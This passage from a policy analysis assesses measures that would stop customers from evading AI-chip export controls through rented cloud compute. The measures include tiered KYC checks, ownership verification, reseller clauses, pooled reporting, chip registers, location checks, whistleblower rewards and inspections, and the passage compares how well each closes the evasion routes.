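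If the provider watches the customer for three more weeks, it may learn which other accounts share the same bank, who logs in and where the money comes from. Meanwhile, the customer performs about another 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

A provider takes a legal risk if it keeps a suspicious account open to watch the customer secretly. Once the provider knows that a restricted company is behind the account, supplying more chips for that customer without a licence could be an offence. Banks have a similar problem, but American investigators can ask a bank in writing to keep a suspicious account open while they trace the money. Nothing comparable seems to exist for compute providers.

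A prosecution deters other people only if they hear about it, but publicity also makes later attribution harder because they learn from the evidence what to avoid. The next people to swap serial numbers will presumably look for cameras first. Heavy penalties also give providers a good reason not to search their old records if they expect a fine for every evader they report, although a reward for whistleblowers might bring some of those cases to light.

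Which goal should come first depends on the customer. Cutting off a criminal group that runs a downloaded model on 24 GPUs would delay little, and the provider can learn a lot by watching the group. The provider should cut off a company that is two weeks from finishing a frontier model, because nobody can take the weights back. But the provider often has to decide before it knows which kind of customer it has. One compromise is to leave the account open, refuse any request for more chips and blame the worldwide shortage, which is a believable excuse in 2026. This works only if the customer still needs more chips.

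## Measures proposed to make screening harder to evade

Egan and Heim published the first full proposal for a screening scheme in 2023, when American cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting their AI chips. The government would set a threshold, measured in total computing operations, and revise it as training methods improved. Providers would identify the customers above it, look for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched an official description of a high-risk customer. The Commerce Department would hire people who could run the scheme, and the United States would try to get other countries to adopt it. Egan and Heim advised against banning Chinese customers outright, because a provider can cut off access to rented chips at any time, which is impossible once chips have been exported.

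The United States has since adopted part of this. The remote access rule requires data centers to investigate their customers and does not impose a ban, but its threshold is based on speed rather than total operations. No federal law requires providers to report large training runs, and no common international standard exists. Most of the other proposals try to fill these gaps or to catch customers who would pass an ordinary KYC check by lying.

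### Stricter checks for larger purchases

A provider could tighten its checks in several steps, since a single threshold is a crude way to ask more of large customers than of small ones. In a hypothetical schedule, a customer renting up to 40 GPUs would need a bank card and a sanctions check. Above 40 it would have to be a registered company, above 300 it would have to prove who owns it, and above 760 it would have to name everyone who will use the machines.

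Providers already limit how many GPUs a customer can use, to protect themselves from unpaid bills, and these limits seem to keep most false identities down to a few hundred GPUs. But Ho and Parks got their limits raised by talking to staff. A schedule would therefore have to require the check at each increase, not just at sign-up, and prevent the sales team from waiving it. With those two conditions, it should work very well against false personal identities.

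A front company would get through more easily, since its registration papers are real. The extra questions still help a little, because each answer gives investigators another statement they may later prove false. A customer who splits a job among several providers stays on a low step of the schedule at each one, and a foreign host with no interest in checking customers can ignore the schedule.

The burden of documenting ownership would fall mostly on new companies. A bank can produce its ownership papers in an afternoon, but a three-person start-up with an overseas investor might need weeks, and in a GPU shortage the provider may sell the capacity to another customer in the meantime.

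### Verified ownership

The remote access rule already requires data centers to look into direct and indirect ownership or control. Verifying this is harder, because the provider usually starts from an ownership chart that the customer drew. The check would be stronger if someone with no stake in the sale compared the chart with company registers, shareholder agreements and the source of the customer's money.

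US export rules already contain a model for independent checks on customer screening, though they use it for a different purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an independent laboratory to test certain chips before they go to China. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, must not be under Chinese control and must have no financial interest in the deal. It confirms how fast the chip is, but the bureau lets the buyer describe its own procedures for checking who will use the chip.

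An outside report on a customer's ownership would probably cost thousands of dollars, so it makes sense only for customers above a certain size. That cost is trivial for a customer spending $1 million a month but prohibitive for one renting 50 GPUs.

No provider seems to have published results from checks this thorough. The shell-company experiments suggest that many firms could ignore a duty to identify owners. A nominee with a plausible source of wealth could also pass the checks, particularly if a government supplied the money. But checking both who controls a customer and where its money comes from would block most of the easy ways for an ordinary company to hide behind a front.

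Verification can also expose a reseller secretly owned by its own customer, and it lets a provider see that two tenants have the same owner and count them together. It makes invented company owners harder to use, but does nothing about a small customer who rents as an individual.

### Making resellers name their buyers

A provider's contracts can bind the reseller, which is the party that knows the user. They can require the reseller to identify its buyers, impose the same duty on any buyer that resells, and open its records to an audit. A reseller that lies would lose its supply.

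The most developed official version is the licence condition that the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced on 15 January 2026. It covers chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, with a TPP below 21,000, exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. The bureau had presumed that it would refuse such exports. It now considers them case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions, several of which concern remote users:

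- The exporter must obtain a description of the recipient's KYC procedures and send it to the bureau. The procedures have to keep out military and intelligence users, companies on the Entity List and some other prohibited parties.
- The exporter must list the intended remote users who are in any of eight countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one.
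- If the recipient rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that neither the recipient nor any of its cloud customers will give prohibited parties access to models trained on them. They also can't pass the weights to a user whom the application didn't disclose, unless the bureau agrees.

The last condition goes further than most KYC proposals because it covers the trained model as well as the chip. It also had the odd result that, for ten months, a cloud company in Shanghai could get H200s only if its remote users were listed, while one in Johor could rent much faster Blackwell chips to Chinese companies without such a list.

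The list can still be incomplete. A front company in Singapore with a Chinese parent should appear on it, but will be left off if it hides its parent from whoever compiles the list. The condition also relies on a Chinese company to report honestly to a foreign government about its customers. The bureau promises to "routinely confirm" the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but its record of visiting buyers in China is poor.

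It expected about 100 more licence applications a year, adding 28.3 hours of paperwork in total. That is 17 minutes per application, which almost certainly excludes the time a cloud company needs to identify all its remote users. The company also sends its honest customers' names to the US government, and that alone may lead some of those customers to use Huawei chips.

No results from the condition have been published yet. Reseller clauses should generally work well where the reseller needs continued supply, as Indosat does, and badly where it can close and reopen under another name. They don't help against a buyer that deceives the reseller about who it is or who owns it, and a host that doesn't care who its tenants are won't enforce the clauses.

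### Adding up use over time

Under the remote access rule, a customer can keep 700 H100s indefinitely. At 40% of full speed, these would perform about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in two years, well above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Providers could detect this by keeping a running total of each customer's compute use. Egan and Heim point out that providers already bill by the chip-hour, so the total would be easy to calculate. One H100-hour at 40% of full speed is about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, so the threshold is roughly 7 million H100-hours.

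If the count of a customer's compute use never resets, anyone who keeps using compute will eventually exceed the threshold. A company that serves a chatbot from 200 H100s would reach 7 million H100-hours in four years without training anything. If the provider counts only the past 12 months, it won't flag the chatbot company, but it will also miss a developer who trains on 750 H100s indefinitely. Seferis and Fist's detection method addresses this by adding a limit on the rate of compute use, which causes more false alarms.

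A single provider's total is only a partial answer to splitting anyway, since the customer can take the next piece of the job elsewhere.

### Pooling reports across providers

To catch a customer who uses several providers, somebody has to add up the purchases from all of them. Egan and Heim argued that providers would need to cooperate with one another and with the government to limit evasion. They asked the government to publish guidance on how providers could share information without breaking antitrust law.

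Sharing customer information between providers creates an antitrust problem. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft told each other how many GPUs each customer rents, they could use the information to divide up the market or keep prices high. Some providers also compete with their customers. Google, for example, builds its own AI models, so a start-up has good reason to keep Google from learning that it has just reserved 5,000 GPUs from another provider.

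A central body could receive providers' reports and tell a provider only that a customer needs a closer look. Providers could also send coded identifiers instead of names. Simple coding wouldn't hide much, because each country has only so many company registration numbers, and anyone who knew the method could code them all and look for matches. To prevent this, the central body would need a secret key. Honest customers would also have to trust that body with a fairly complete picture of who is training what.

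Pooling usage data across compute providers would sacrifice some customer privacy, because it would reveal information that no single provider had before. Egan and Heim wrote that oversight through providers needs no such sacrifice, because each provider already knows how much compute its customers use, but that holds only if providers keep their data separate.

Pooled reporting of compute has a partial precedent in American banking. Since 2001 a federal law has protected banks from liability, under certain conditions, when they share suspicions about money laundering. Compute providers have no equivalent protection, and no country seems to have tried pooled reporting of compute, so there is no direct evidence of how well it would work.

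A pool could also link false accounts that reuse the same card or device at different providers, much as Anthropic did within its own service. A pool would be weak against front companies unless somebody had verified their owners, because three fronts with the same owner would appear as three customers. A reseller would also appear under its own name, not its customers' names. Foreign hosts could stay out of the pool.

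Pooled reports would reveal customers who stay just below the remote access limit at several unlinked sites. This is probably lawful, so the law would have to change as well.

### Registers of chips and clusters

Rahman recommends a register in which owners must report when they acquire, transfer or scrap an AI chip. Fist and Grunewald proposed one in 2023 to stop smuggling. A register is particularly useful against dispersed training, which wastes computing power and so needs more chips in total.

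Other proposals would require whole clusters to be registered. The October 2023 executive order, which has lapsed, required reports on clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at full speed. A proposed international agreement by Scher and colleagues (2025) would set the limit at the equivalent of 16 H100s. Rahman shows that an evader could exploit even that low limit by using older chips. Fifty A100s are about as fast as 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory instead of 1,280, so each site can hold a much larger model. He therefore proposes also requiring registration of clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. In his simulations, this forces the evader to run about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and adds roughly 50% to the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run.

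Rahman thinks the memory limit would be a small burden because ordinary servers fall well below it. That was true of servers with eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes. But by his own figures a Blackwell chip can have 192 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has 1,536 gigabytes and would need registering, as would a great many university laboratories and small companies.

The main weakness of a chip register is that it would miss chips sold before it opened, which an evader can combine with registered chips in the same training run. It is also of limited use for screening because it records who owns the chips, while an evader who rents is trying to hide who uses them. The register would still give officials a list of hosts to question, including hosts abroad and small sites that might run parts of a larger job.

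### Checking where a chip is

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a valid answer within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometers away. It could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers away and would need at least 17 milliseconds for the round trip. An evader can make a reply slower but not faster, so the method fails mainly if somebody extracts the key and puts it in a decoy, or if the chip stops answering.

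The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for such checks, reports that working prototypes exist on H100s. Rahman is more cautious and notes that chips without suitable firmware can't be upgraded later. These views are compatible, since a demonstration on a cooperative owner's H100 doesn't show how well the check would work against an owner trying to defeat it.

Nvidia already has some of the technology for tracking chips. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country a chip is in. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, Nvidia wouldn't elaborate on whether the software could prevent smuggling. The software is a tool for the chips' owner,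 so by itself it wouldn't stop an owner from lying about where the chips are.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of verification for exported chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

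The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March, a week after prosecutors indicted a Supermicro co-founder (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Semafor reported White House opposition in August. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of chip bills for the defense package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The Chip Security Act is not yet law.

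Even if the Chip Security Act passes this month, it may not lead to location checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a self-described non-expert, quotes the committee's text, which lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits. The department would have a year to impose one. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, until the end of 2030. The text also allows, but doesn't require, the department to record the location and end user of each exported chip.

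The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would spend $12 million under the bill through 2031, if Congress provides the money. Chipmakers would also have costs. Legitimate owners mostly worry that a tracking feature could let hackers in or be used to disable their chips remotely. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that an earlier draft of the bill addressed this by prohibiting features that weaken security or disable a chip without due process. Foster plans to go further next year with a bill requiring a licence to operate advanced GPUs. The system would verify the licence before a chip could connect.

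Location checks are of limited help in customer screening because they reveal nothing about the tenant. A Chinese company renting chips in Johor wants them to stay there, so they would pass every location check while the company used them. The checks can stop a host from secretly selling its chips to China, and they can show officials which foreign buildings to look at.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

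The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed on 20 May 2026, would pay insiders to report evasion schemes. Under the text in the Congressional Record (2026), a whistleblower would receive 10% to 30% of the fine that the government collects as a result of the information. Foreigners could qualify, including, for example, an engineer at a Malaysian data center. Informants could report anonymously, though they may have to identify themselves to get paid. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a report is credible.

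The bill was still pending in the House in June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026), and there is no sign of a vote since. It will lapse in early January unless the House acts.

Rahman favors rewards because they need no new hardware and become more effective as a scheme grows. If each of n insiders has an independent chance s of reporting, the chance that at least one does is

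1 − (1 − s)^n

If each of five insiders has a 2% chance of reporting the evasion, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. A developer that runs 34 sites with three people at each has 102 insiders, which raises the chance to 87%. But this calculation applies to an evader that owns its sites. If it rents them, the technicians see an ordinary customer and have nothing to report, so the useful informants are the developer's own engineers, the front company's staff and the resellers.

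The best evidence comes from finance, where a similar program at the US securities regulator has recovered billions of dollars. Several details of the chip bill would make it weaker for compute. The reward is a share of the money collected, so if a front company has only $200,000 to pay a $10 million fine, the informant gets $20,000 to $60,000. An informant whose report leads only to an Entity List entry gets nothing. And the bill generally excludes people who learned of a violation through compliance work, unless at least 120 days have passed since they reported it internally. The employee who runs the KYC checks may therefore have to wait longer than a 90-day training run lasts. (There are exceptions, for example if the company is obstructing an investigation.)

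Under the bill, informants who suffer retaliation can win reinstatement and double back pay, but only by suing in an American court, so the protection won't reassure many potential informants in Johor or Shenzhen. Honest companies would have to deal with some mistaken or malicious reports. The bill limits these by requiring anyone who wants an award to submit their information under penalty of perjury.

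Rewards for informants could expose hidden owners, resellers, split jobs and negligent foreign hosts, but only if an insider knows and reports it. They would not help against someone who acts alone with a borrowed passport, because no colleague would be there to report it.

### Inspections

An inspector who arrives at short notice can count the machines and read the host's records. Rahman points to the United States and Russia, which inspected each other's nuclear sites 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022. Finding one site of a dispersed training run can expose the others, since its network records show the addresses it exchanges updates with. He advises inspecting suspected sites at the same time, because training runs that use newer methods can continue after losing a few sites.

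Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act provides only for "periodic" audits, which would let a host move things before the inspector comes. Random visits avoid this, but they are not much use against rentals without good records. Suppose inspectors made a total of 20 random visits a year among Malaysia's 117 data centers. The chance of visiting a particular host during a 90-day rental would be about 4%. If the host had to keep login and payment records for a year afterwards, a visit during the rental or the following year could uncover it, and the chance would rise to about 21%.

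Inspections are the most direct remedy for a host that avoids finding out who its tenants are. They can uncover evidence of resale, such as engineers logging in from a company that isn't on the lease. But they won't reveal that the person who signed the lease used someone else's name or, as the Megaspeed case suggests, who really controls a tenant.

Honest tenants have to accept that an official may see confidential records. The larger difficulty is that American officials need the host country's permission to enter.

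### Penalties for countries that tolerate evasion

The remote access rule is meant to obtain that kind of cooperation by threatening governments with penalties. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it may impose import restrictions, add licence requirements, or downgrade a country's status in the US export control system. It has not announced any such penalty in the rule's first two weeks.

The threat may already have had some effect. Malaysia told data centers not to serve the newly listed Megaspeed companies, though it might have done so anyway to protect a large industry. The measure addresses lax foreign hosts only indirectly, since a government can cooperate fully and still fail to spot a well-made front company.

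The threatened licence requirement would burden everyone in the country. A Malaysian hospital that wants eight GPUs would face the same licence queue as a smuggler's shell company. Carrying out the threat could also reduce US influence, because a government that has lost access to American chips has less reason to help.

### Rahman's ranking

Rahman rates six countermeasures against a developer that trains on many small sites, relying on his own judgement rather than on tests.

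| Measure | Against non-state evaders | Against states | Burden on others | Does he recommend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower rewards | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
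| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

Capping each site's connection speed would work, but the caps would be very hard to impose. In one model, cutting the speed from 100 to 10 megabits per second raises the hardware cost of a 10^25 FLOP run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. The average American home connection downloads at 310 megabits per second, so a government would have to slow down entire neighborhoods to enforce such a cap.

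Traffic monitoring by internet companies works badly because each site needs less than 40 megabits a second, the traffic is encrypted, and the evader can make its pattern irregular. The earlier estimate was that a compute provider could easily notice 40 terabytes of updates, which is about what 40 megabits a second adds up to over 90 days. The provider has an easier task because it is examining one customer that it knows is running GPUs, while an internet company would have to find the same traffic among millions of households streaming films.

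The ranking also assumes that the evader owns its chips. Chip tracking should rank lower if the evader rents them, because the chips are where they should be and belong to an honest host. Renting weakens whistleblowing less, but whistleblowing still depends on insiders who know what the customer is doing.

### Which measures close which routes

In the table below, "strong" means the measure would stop most evaders from using that route if providers and officials carried it out properly. "Partial" means it would make the route slower, more expensive or easier to trace. "None" means it does not address the fact the evader is concealing. "Location" refers to hosts in countries where American officials can't freely inspect.

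| Measure | Identity | Ownership | Resale | Splitting | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter checks for larger purchases | Strong | Partial | None | None | None |
| Verified ownership | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial | None |
| Clauses binding resellers | None | None | Strong | None | None |
| Running total at one provider | None | None | None | Partial | None |
| Pooled reports | Partial | None | None | Strong | None |
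| Register of chips and clusters | None | None | None | Partial | Partial |
| Location checks | None | None | None | None | Partial |
| Whistleblower rewards | None | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Inspections | None | None | Partial | Partial | Strong |
| Penalties for countries | None | None | None | None | Partial |

The smallest set of measures that includes a strong one against every evasion route is stricter checks for larger purchases, verified ownership, reseller clauses, pooled reports and inspections. Pooled reports work only if somebody has verified the owners, and inspectors abroad may need the threat of penalties to gain access. Whistleblower rewards would be a cheap addition that helps a little on four of the five routes.

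Most of the proposed combination of measures doesn't exist yet. Federal rules require ownership checks and, for certain chips going to China, require exporters to pass on the names of remote users. Larger customers face closer checks mainly because providers want to be paid. Inspections are rare, and pooled reporting is still a proposal.

Even used together, these measures would miss a thief who takes over an honest customer's account, and probably a government with a well-established front company. A host that falsifies its own records could evade all of them except a very good inspection or an informant. None of the measures would affect someone who rents three servers to run a downloaded model, unless providers extended the strictest checks to thousands of ordinary start-ups.
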